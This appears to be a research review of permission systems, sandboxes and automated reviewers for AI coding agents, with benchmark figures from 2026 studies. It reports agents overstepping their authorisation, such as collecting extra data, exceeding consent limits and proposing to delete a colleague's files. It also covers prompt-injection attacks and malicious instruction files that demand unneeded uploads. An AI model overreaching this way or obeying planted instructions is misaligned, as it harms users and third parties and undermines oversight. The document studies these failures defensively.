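Kimi also objected in 1 of 30 harmless trials, so its three objections probably reflect general caution. Nothing in the individual actions was wrong, so the judges weren't careless in approving them. Pandey and colleagues report no matching test in which judges saw two harmless runs together, so the 30 of 30 in the last row doesn't rule out a judge that objects to every pair.

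The third test concerned consent, which a single-run checker can enforce. An agent based on Qwen3-30B did a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable but the total had a limit. With no guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose barely helped, with 20 failures in 60 runs. A guard that counted disclosures and stopped the agent at the limit reduced failures to 0 of 60 and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit under any guard. The experiment supports adding a cumulative count, though the need for one depends on the model.

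Finally, they audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no failures. It refused an injected instruction to forward a document in all 10 trials, and it stayed within a narrow consent limit in all 10 trials of a second task. In 80 trials of the scheduling case, its offers didn't depend on the hidden reason. With so few trials, the results are compatible with true failure rates of up to 26 percent on each of the first two tasks and 3.7 percent on the third, at 95 percent confidence. The first analysis of the scheduling trials, which used a program to count a word in the replies, had reported a leak. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions.

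The same model, Sonnet 4.6, did much worse on a different benchmark. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with an acceptable way to finish and a tempting shortcut beyond what the task authorised. No attacker was involved. The model took an unauthorised step in 57 percent of runs, most often by collecting more data than it needed. For example, an agent asked to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for background. For 86 percent of the tasks analysed, at least one model finished without overstepping, so the shortcuts were mostly unnecessary.

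The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Cao and colleagues chose tasks that invite overreach and call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. They also based some boundaries on unwritten professional norms, about which reasonable people could disagree. They checked 20 tasks and found that only 70 percent had an acceptable path that worked.

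Small constructed tasks can show that a failure is possible while every check passes, and they let researchers compare guards under the same conditions. Because the researcher sets the limit, there is usually little doubt about whether the agent broke it. These tasks can't show how often the failure occurs at work, where the calendar is messier and nobody has written down exactly what may be shared. Pandey and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on their tasks, but they acknowledge that the tasks are synthetic and that stating a real purpose limit can take a good deal of human judgement.

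### Permission budgets in ChainCaps

A system can attach limits to the data when checking actions one by one isn't enough. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, do this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Their starting example is an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each call is allowed, but salary data has left the company. They call this permission laundering.

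ChainCaps gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of things the agent may still do with it. This budget is not an amount, so it wouldn't stop the two refunds. A permission can have a scope. Data that the agent may write anywhere in `/tmp` may also go in `/tmp/reports`, but permission to write it in `/tmp/reports` doesn't extend to the rest of `/tmp`.

When a tool combines several inputs, the output keeps only the permissions that all of them share and that the tool's description lets through:

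*B*(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ *B*(input₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(inputₖ)

One of the paper's examples combines salary data, which the agent may only display to the user, with public news. Suppose the news and the summarising tool both allow displaying and sending:

| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| Salary data | {display} |
| Public news | {display, send} |
| What the summarising tool lets through | {display, send} |
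| Summary | {display} ∩ {display, send} ∩ {display, send} = {display} |

The user can read the summary on screen, but if the agent tries to send it, the proxy blocks the call. A summary of the news alone would keep the budget {display, send}. The agent can't get around the block by rewording or reformatting the salary summary, because each new version has a budget no larger than the last.

Jiang and colleagues state this as a non-amplification theorem. If ChainCaps allows an action and nobody has approved an exception, then every original source that contributed to the action had the necessary permission from the start. This holds because an intersection can remove members from a set but never add any. If "send" is in the final budget, it was in the budget of every earlier input, back to the sources.

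The theorem holds only for data movements visible to the proxy, and only if the tools' descriptions are correct. It also doesn't show that the user wanted a given action. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), which proves a related theorem about agents whose authority changes over time, states that its guarantee doesn't cover the user's intent or flows of information between separately permitted actions. ChainCaps does cover many of those flows.

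### What the budgets cost and how well they work

A proxy can't detect which parts of a conversation led the model to write a particular message. ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the whole conversation and narrows it whenever new data enters. If the scheduling assistant read calendar entries marked display-only, it couldn't send any proposal afterwards, whether or not the reasons had influenced it. This would prevent the leak, but it would also block the task unless someone approved an exception. Such blocking is the false-alarm side of Pandey and colleagues' trade-off. Starting each task with a fresh conversation budget reduced wrongly blocked runs from 45 to 20 percent on a set of difficult harmless tasks.

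Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 adversarial and 26 harmless tasks, with three runs per task for each of five models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
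| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Most of the remaining failures occurred when data moved in ways the proxy couldn't observe. An attack counted as successful if restricted data was sent or used outside its budget, so the test measures how well ChainCaps enforces its budgets, not whether those budgets are right. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the tasks concentrate on this kind of failure, so the first column doesn't describe ordinary use.

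Each tool needs a manifest that describes what the tool reads and where its output may go. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack and completed every harmless task when experts wrote the manifests. With manifests written from a checklist, it blocked 90.9 percent of attacks. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3 percent and completed only half the harmless tasks. People writing manifests can make the same kind of mistake as people writing permission rules.

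A high average block rate can hide such mistakes. Karunanithi (2026) points out in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* that a collection of tools can leak data if even one confidential source has a description that is too generous. If each of *S* descriptions independently has probability *p* of this error, the chance of at least one opening is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*S*. At an error rate of 8 percent, the chance is about 22 percent for 3 confidential sources and over 99 percent for 60, although the manifests block 92 percent of attacks in both cases.

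Karunanithi then had fifteen language models write manifests for 114 real tools from four services, including GitHub. On average, the manifests blocked 89 percent of attacks, but 9 of the 15 sets left at least one opening, meaning a path the system would accept, though an attacker might never find it. The formula predicts openings in practically all 15 sets. There were fewer because some models made many mistakes and others almost none. When the models also received the organisation's policy, three frontier models made only one such mistake between them in 279 decisions, but it still left a set open.

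### Shell commands and blocked agents

Shell commands are a particular problem for permission budgets, because a manifest can't list in advance everything a command might read or send. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that tracks data while the command runs. The shell records which files and sites the command actually uses and combines the restrictions on them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read anything made from both. The shell holds back changes to files until the command finishes, and prompts the user only if the result would break a policy.

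Kim and colleagues' method required fewer approvals than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. It needed 5.8 times fewer per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of terminal tasks. The agent's completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively.

Permissions that can only shrink may leave an agent unable to finish its job. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that has read one untrusted document can lose the use of its other tools for the rest of the session. In their system, a temporary copy of the agent can read the document and return only an answer in a fixed form, such as one choice from a short list, so the main agent keeps its permissions. A person or program can also approve one exact call without widening the agent's other permissions. In their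 tests, the agent completed between 64.2 and 91 percent of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The fixed form limits how much a hostile document can pass on, but the copy can still choose a false answer from the list.

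## Surveys of the permission settings people actually use

Published estimates of how common broad allow rules are differ widely. A scan of public projects found such rules in 2.5 percent, while Anthropic's figures suggest that between a quarter and a half of Claude Code's active command-line users have one. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in which files the researchers could see and which denominators they used.

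### Red Hat's scan of public repositories

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu et al., 2026) examines 3,171 public GitHub repositories. The team, at Red Hat, found candidates through GitHub's topic labels, projects' introductory pages that mention agent settings files, thirty public lists of recommended projects, and plugin marketplaces. They dropped about two thirds of the 9,295 candidates, mostly because these had no agent configuration or only written instructions.

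Of the remaining repositories, 2,660 were assembled setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as tool servers, hooks and skills (packaged instructions for a particular task). The other 511 were collections of skills for people to add to their own agents.

The team counted a line in a file as a security exposure if it pre-approved a broad class of commands or named an outside program without specifying an exact version.

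| Exposure | What the file contains | Share of all 2,660 setups | Share of setups with that kind of component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned tool server | A tool server's package with no version number | 9.8% | 24.5% of 1,063 |
| Broad skill pre-approval | A skill that approves a wide range of commands for itself | 3.8% | 5.1% of 1,988 |
| Broad execution grant | A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` in the settings | 2.5% | 12.6% of 533 |
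| Any of the three | | 15.4% | |

The last column matters most for execution grants. Only 533 setups had any hooks or settings, and some of those had hooks but no command allowlist, so even 12.6 percent may understate the share of allowlists that are broad.

An unpinned tool server affects what the agent can do, even though it isn't a permission rule. The same configuration line can start a different program after an update, so checking the server's code before installing it covers only one version. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't confine the server.

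Claude Code drops a skill's pre-approvals at the user's next message, and ask and deny rules still apply while the pre-approvals are in effect. The field's name, `allowed-tools`, is easy to misread because the field only removes permission prompts, like the similarly named list for developers.

### From a line in a file to effective permissions

Kapner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: that a declaration exists, that it has a particular meaning in a product, and that someone's installation actually uses it. Their scan covers the first and they draw on vendors' documentation for the second, but they did not measure the third.

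Counting a shared `Bash(python:*)` rule, for example, overstates the agent's authority if the developer who downloads the project works in auto mode or has a matching deny rule. Otherwise, the rule can let the agent do everything the developer's account can do.

A scan of a project's files can also understate an agent's authority. A repository with no broad rules may belong to a developer who starts every session in bypassPermissions mode and has cloud credentials on the same computer, and neither would appear in the scan.

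A setting's effect also depends on the software version. Since version 2.1.257, Claude Code has ignored requests for bypassPermissions mode in a project's shared or local settings. The team left these requests out of its totals because counting them as grants would overstate what current versions permit.

It did try once to find a dangerous combination automatically. An experimental check looked for a component that reads credentials and is linked to one that uses the network. It flagged six repositories, but none had the suspected leak. Five used a key as intended, with the service that had issued it. In the sixth, the check mistook code that counts tokens, the units of text a model processes, for code that reads a credential. Two components can be linked without secret data passing between them. The six false alarms also don't show that such leaks are rare, because nobody measured how many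 the check missed.

### The mistake about "find"

The `find` command searches for files, but some of its options delete the files it finds or run another program on them. The Red Hat scanner therefore classed a rule allowing every `find` command as permission to run anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, such a rule in Claude Code can't approve a `find` command that runs programs or deletes or writes files, and in Manual mode Claude Code still prompts the user.

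After noticing this mistake, Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings, 36 from settings and 26 from skills. The number of setups with a broad execution grant fell from 83 to 67, so the mistake had inflated that count by about a quarter.

The team used a second program to recheck the flagged repositories, and it confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings on which it could reach a result. Because the team had written both programs with the same mistaken belief about `find`, the second repeated the error. Comparing their results could reveal coding mistakes, but not a misunderstanding of Claude Code built into both programs.

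One author also reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the recorded labels 93.3 percent of the time. Agreement was only 70.7 percent for the 157 disputed cases that the team had given to a language model to judge. Accepting or rejecting all of these cases barely changes the share of setups with any reported problem, including formatting faults, which stays between 17.8 and 18.3 percent.

The scanner's interpretation of `find` was correct earlier in the year, before version 2.1.113 introduced the exception on 17 April 2026 (Anthropic, *Changelog*). In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) found that 29.0 percent of the personal Claude Code settings files it collected from GitHub contained a rule for `find`. UpGuard warned that these rules could let the agent run any command, which was accurate at the time. After the April update, the same rules granted much less, although nobody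 had edited them.

### Usage data from Anthropic and OpenAI

Vendors can see settings that never reach a public repository. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, as of June, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for the shell. It also reported that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which can run practically any program.

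It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of the users who wrote rules. In the first case, 48 percent of active users have a broad rule, and almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote a broad one. In the second, about 24 percent of all users have a broad rule. Either figure is far above the Red Hat rate.

Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point used bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes anyone who clicked once to stop prompts for a test suite, so the number indicates how common it is to remove prompts, not how much authority people give away.

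The more serious number is that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode. In such a session the agent can run unlisted commands without asking, so the breadth of the allow rules hardly matters. But Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments such as containers, and the figure doesn't separate those sessions from ones on a developer's own computer. It also counts sessions rather than people, so heavy users have more influence on it. Familiarity with the tool evidently doesn't make people more sparing with permissions. The Decoder, describing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

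*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python", but gives no percentage. In Codex, such a rule lets the commands run outside the sandbox as well as without prompts. One saved rule always allowed a command that launched Codex without limits, so a confined session could start an unconfined one.

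These users worked at the company that makes the tool, and OpenAI's published example of a staff rule covers only a few inspection commands, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main explanation. Trębacz and colleagues blame the default settings, which stop the agent for ordinary network requests and simple Python scripts, so people get tired of answering prompts. Some users may also have accepted a broad pattern they would not have written themselves, because UpGuard notes that Claude Code's prompts could suggest approving a command with any arguments. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make narrow rules easier to create by adding a command that searches past sessions for common read-only actions and proposes an allowlist for them.

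Anthropic and OpenAI both published their figures while promoting an automated reviewer as the remedy, so they had a reason to stress how badly people manage permissions by hand. Neither described its counting method in detail. Still, two competitors with differently designed products observed the same behaviour, and the rules are just as broad whatever the companies' motives.

### Why public files and private settings give different rates

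| Source | Sample | Broad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Kapner and colleagues | 2,660 public setups, September 2026 | 2.5% have a broad execution grant |
| Kapner and colleagues | The 533 of those with hooks or settings | 12.6% |
| UpGuard | 18,470 personal settings files on GitHub, January 2026 | 14.5% allow Python, 14.4% Node, 2.6% a new shell |
| Anthropic | Active command-line users, June 2026 | 5% allow any command, another 43% an interpreter |
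| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, April 2026 | A "sizable minority" allow Python |

The main reason for the difference is where Claude Code saves people's approvals. When a user answers a shell prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the rule in a local settings file, separate from the one a team shares. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that developers leave this local file out of the shared repository. Rules that apply to all of a user's projects are in the home folder, which isn't part of any repository. A public project therefore contains mainly the rules its maintainers chose to share, while the rules people saved to get rid of a prompt mostly stay on their own computers.

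UpGuard's sample consists of normally private local files that developers published anyway. Python alone appears in 14.5 percent of them, nearly six times the Red Hat rate for shells, interpreters and similar commands together. The difference may partly reflect the samples, since projects that advertise themselves as reusable setups are probably tidier than average, and people who publish private settings files may be less careful.

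Most repositories also have no settings to count. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,853 established repositories that use such tools. No more than 20 percent of those configured for Claude Code had a settings file, and instruction files were often the only configuration. The share of all repositories that have broad rules is therefore low, even if broad rules are common among the repositories that have any rules.

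The last difference is that UpGuard counts files, each covering one project, while Anthropic counts each user once, however many projects that user has. If every project had an independent 14.5 percent chance of containing a Python rule, a user with four projects would have at least one such rule with probability 1 − (1 − 0.145)⁴, or about 47 percent. The chances aren't independent, because someone who writes the rule in one project is likely to write it in the next, but the calculation still indicates that both figures could be right.

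Timing may explain some of the rest, because UpGuard collected its files at least five months before Anthropic's June count, and Anthropic said in August that the share of users with these rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A week after that announcement, auto mode started becoming the default, so a user's settings can now include a broad rule that is suspended in most sessions.

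Anthropic's figures are therefore better for estimating how many people have given an agent broad permissions, although their wording is unclear. The Red Hat figures are better for estimating what someone might get when downloading another person's setup. Other researchers can check the Red Hat figures because the team published its data and recorded the exact version of each repository.

### Deny rules and written prohibitions

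People write far fewer restrictions than permissions. In UpGuard's sample, 22.2 percent of settings files allowed the command that deletes files, and only 1.1 percent contained any deny rule. Some users may have had deny rules in another settings file.

UpGuard also warns that an agent allowed to run `git add`, `git commit` and `git push` can change code and publish it without anyone reviewing it first. Rules for these commands appeared in 32.6, 24.5 and 19.7 percent of files respectively. UpGuard doesn't report how many files had all three, but the share can't be more than 19.7 percent and could be much lower. Surveys that count one kind of entry at a time don't show how often entries occur together, which is the most important question for layered settings.

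Deny rules are scarce, but many developers write limits as instructions to the model. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which hold a project's written guidance for Claude Code. A search for words such as "must" and "never" produced 4,661 candidate passages, and a language model classed 870 of them as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

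Only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be. A deny rule can express "Never run npm publish", which concerns one command for releasing software. The rule "never put customer secrets in logs" looks equally firm in the file, but no built-in setting can express it because someone or something has to judge what counts as a secret.

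The search found about two thirds of the relevant rules, so the percentages describe only those. Yan also checked only whether a matching control existed, not whether the project had turned it on. Some of these projects may enforce the same rule with a hook, and others may have no enforcement even where a simple deny rule would work.

Yan made a mistake similar to the one about `find`. The study's reference table of Claude Code's controls described `additionalDirectories` as restricting the folders a tool may touch, but the setting gives access to more folders. A later check found that the error did not affect any results. Still, two research projects cataloguing permission settings each got one wrong in a way that reversed or greatly changed its meaning, and an ordinary user reading the same documentation in a hurry would probably do no better.

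### Testing whether a task needs a permission

Surveys can show that a permission is broad but not that it is excessive, because that depends on the task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of agent skills, found that excess privileges were common and concluded that the same action can be acceptable for one task and excessive for another.

*Aletheia* tests this directly by taking permissions away. It examines the instruction files in a repository, which an attacker can use to make an agent ask for access it doesn't need. The procedure has four steps:

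1. A language model reads the instruction file and lists each permission it requests.
2. An agent does a programming task in a sandbox that grants all of them.
3. The agent starts the task afresh in a sandbox that lacks one of the permissions. It still sees the original instructions.
4. The same tests check the finished work from both runs.

The last two steps repeat for each permission on the list, always starting from the full set, so a file that requests *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs. A permission *p* counts as unnecessary if

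Pass(*Y*) and Pass(*Y*₋ₚ) and *A*(*C*₋ₚ) ⊊ *A*(*C*).

Here *Y* is the work from the full sandbox, and *Y*₋ₚ is the work from the sandbox without *p*. *A*(*C*) and *A*(*C*₋ₚ) are the sets of actions the two sandboxes permit. The third condition requires that removing *p* takes away some access, which it may not do if another permission covers the same file.

In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the instruction file requires the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the server. If the agent can still rename the function with the connection blocked, the task didn't need the connection, and the test flags the file as suspicious.

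*Aletheia* flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in its evaluation and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Tests on the harmless files took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. But every test used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same task, renaming a function. That task needs almost no access, so an unrelated upload is easy to detect. A harmless file that asked the agent to use a deployment tool would probably also have been flagged, because renaming doesn't need one. The low false-alarm rate may therefore mean that most of the harmless files requested little access beyond what the task already had. Longer tasks could produce quite different results.

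A permission that the test finds unnecessary is unnecessary only if the agent keeps its other permissions. For example, an agent with two editing tools can lose either one and still finish the task, but not both, so removing every permission listed as unnecessary could break the task. A failed run is also weak evidence that a permission is necessary, because the agent might have failed for an unrelated reason.

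The method has so far covered only instruction files. It could in principle be applied to saved allow rules, but it would need a task with tests. It also deletes permissions without trying narrower ones. If a task had to run one Python script, it would fail without permission to run Python, so the method wouldn't flag the "python" rule, even though a rule for that script alone would have been enough.

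## Experiments on human approval and automated review

A permission prompt restrains an agent only if the person answering it sometimes refuses. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93 percent. If a user approves every prompt, Manual mode permits nearly as much as bypassPermissions mode.

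The approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. The same users do reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, but they may just want a different approach. Researchers have to plant dangerous commands among the requests to find out whether people stop them.

### The study of 1,053 testers

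Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published counts are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

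| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the person and the reviewer, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. That is less than one percentage point more than the reviewer would have stopped alone.

Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but some of it may have come from testing a larger share of people who click quickly later on. They reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't describe how the study chose when to show the dangerous prompt.

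The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose files are at risk probably reads more carefully than someone in a test environment, who can reasonably assume that nothing will break. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and 13.6 percent is so low that real users could do much better and still miss most dangerous commands.

Anthropic also gives no count of the harmless commands that auto mode would have blocked in these sessions. That count matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent in this comparison. The reviewer evidently doesn't block everything, since according to Anthropic it blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees.

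### A smaller study in which people refused more

People did much better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and approved 94.1 percent of the necessary ones.

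Several differences between the studies probably explain the gap between 59.6 and 13.6 percent. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so refusing never became unusual. The participants had also just answered questions about what such an assistant should be allowed to do. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to notice one bad shell command in a run of routine ones. Prompts seem to add more restraint when bad requests are common and easy to understand, and with a coding agent they are usually neither.

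In a second group, a model approved 8 of the actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaching ones. Having fewer prompts to answer didn't make participants stricter, and they blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask". When those rules produced prompts about overreaching actions, participants approved 133 of 199, so the rules mostly postponed approval, even though an "ask" rule looks like a restriction in a settings file. For 56 of the prompted actions, participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never do them, yet they approved 24. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to approve everything.

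Nobody's money or data was at stake in this study. Yan also can't explain why the third group approved more, because its members saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them. The study counts fairly harmless actions as overreach. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that developers' self-reported scrutiny depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the repetition may reflect fatigue. Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" can turn an approval given out of fatigue into a lasting rule. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as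 a hypothesis for future studies, that developers review less closely as requests accumulate, so the decline in Anthropic's experiment still needs independent confirmation.

### Auto mode's place among Claude Code's controls

Auto mode replaces only some of the earlier checks. The written rules still apply first, and if a rule decides a call, the call never reaches the reviewer. Most read-only actions and most edits in the working directory also go ahead without review. The reviewer checks the remaining calls, mainly shell commands and network requests.

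With no sandbox, the order works out as follows:

| Proposed action in auto mode | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `git push` | Deny `Bash(git push *)` | Blocked |
| `git push` | Ask `Bash(git push *)` | The user decides |
| `npm test` | Allow `Bash(npm test)` | Runs without review |
| A Python script | Allow `Bash(python:*)` | The reviewer decides, because Claude Code has set the rule aside |
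| An edit to a source file in the project | None | Runs without review |
| A write to a specially protected path | Allow | Usually goes to the reviewer despite the rule |

In auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules so that they can't bypass the reviewer. These rules cover the whole shell, interpreters such as Python, package managers' run commands, and the launching of other agents. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete. Even a narrow rule can let through a harmful argument that its author didn't foresee, so a separate setting, `classifyAllShell`, suspends every shell allow rule during auto mode. Commands then take longer because more of them wait for a decision.

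Claude Code restores the suspended rules when the user leaves auto mode, so switching to Manual mode can reduce review. Suppose a developer with the "python" rule makes that switch to watch a delicate job more closely. The saved rule now approves the Python commands that the reviewer was checking in auto mode, and nobody checks them. To get a prompt for each one, the developer has to delete the rule or add an ask rule.

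The reviewer has its own layers of rules, written in ordinary prose. Anthropic documents hard-deny entries, which nothing overrides, and soft-deny entries, which an allow entry or a user's explicit request for the exact action can override. Claude Code combines the entries from managed settings with the developer's own, so a developer's allow entry can override an organisation's soft-deny entry. An administrator who wants a firm limit needs a hard-deny entry or, better, an ordinary deny rule, which applies before the reviewer runs.

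Someone trying to tighten these rules can also loosen them by accident. If a user creates a soft-deny list to add one prohibition, that list replaces all the built-in soft-deny rules unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. The built-in rules include those on production deployments and on force pushes, which overwrite a shared repository's history.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. This guards against an agent that keeps attempting something the reviewer has refused, but it also leaves the most doubtful requests to users, and people did far worse than the reviewer in the tester study. Users may pay more attention to a rare prompt than to the fiftieth in a row, though neither study tested that.

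### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI describes Codex's Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It reviews requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked site or editing a file outside the writable folders. The user still decides whether Codex may operate other desktop applications.

A command with an allow rule doesn't reach Auto-review either, because the rule already lets it run outside the sandbox. Claude Code suspends a broad "python" rule in auto mode, whereas OpenAI only advises users not to write one, since it removes much of the boundary that Auto-review is meant to protect. The same rule is therefore likely to matter more in a Codex session with Auto-review than in a Claude Code session in auto mode.

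Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

Auto-review approves about 99 percent of the requests it sees, an even higher share than Claude Code's users do. An approval rate is a poor measure of a reviewer, because only a handful of requests matter and the reviewer's value depends on whether it refuses those. The 99 percent figure also comes from requests that users had approved, so it measures agreement with people who may not have been reading closely.

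Trębacz and colleagues tested refusals on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. In these cases, an overeager agent transferred data unintentionally, weakened security or did something irreversible. Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of them, but synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. OpenAI's own testers also found that the reviewer wrongly approved some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to give firm guarantees.

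### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database would rate a 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

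These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often sessions in each mode were flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged in manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual approval sessions (6.3 percent of those flagged) and 72 auto mode sessions (2.4 percent), so auto mode would have the higher overall rate. The true flagging rates could also widen the gap in auto mode's favour.

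Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so people doing the riskiest work may have kept using manual approval, and their mistakes would have been more serious under any reviewer. The sample includes only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it doesn't show that the automated reviewer was the reason.

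Anthropic also commissioned an outside comparison of how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection. None of the attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the success rate against the latest Claude models averaged only 0.09 percent even in bypassPermissions mode, which has no reviewer, so their result provides very little evidence of how much auto mode helped. For Codex, the rate fell from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent with Auto-review, which is much clearer evidence that the sandbox and reviewer together offer protection.

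### Independent tests of automated reviewers

Outside researchers have been less favourable to the reviewers. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how much unneeded authority five protective systems leave open, including auto mode. They took 97 harmless tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, generated tool calls that the tasks didn't need, and recorded which of them each system would allow. The score is

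leakage = (weight of unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (weight of all unneeded calls).

The weights run from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user, such as reading a file, to 27 for an irreversible one that affects other people or money. For two unneeded calls, a balance check with weight 1 and a payment to a stranger with weight 27, the leakage is 1/28 (about 0.04) if the system allows only the balance check and 27/28 (about 0.96) if it allows only the payment.

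Auto mode scored 0.30. The other four systems, in their standard form and with the same model making the decisions, scored between 0.08 and 0.11. A plain list of permitted tool names, with no check on how the agent used them, scored 0.36. However, auto mode refused the fewest legitimate calls, between 4 and 8 of 316, while the others refused between 17 and 102.

Anthropic designed auto mode to stop destructive, irreversible or outward-facing actions, so it can be expected to allow needless reads. But the weights already discount those reads, so a score of 0.30 means it would also have allowed some serious actions. Sharma and colleagues used no coding tasks, and 73 percent of their labels for what a task needs come from their own rules rather than the benchmark's built-in checks.

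Another independent test suggests that a reviewer may allow things a task doesn't need because the user's request doesn't state the limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

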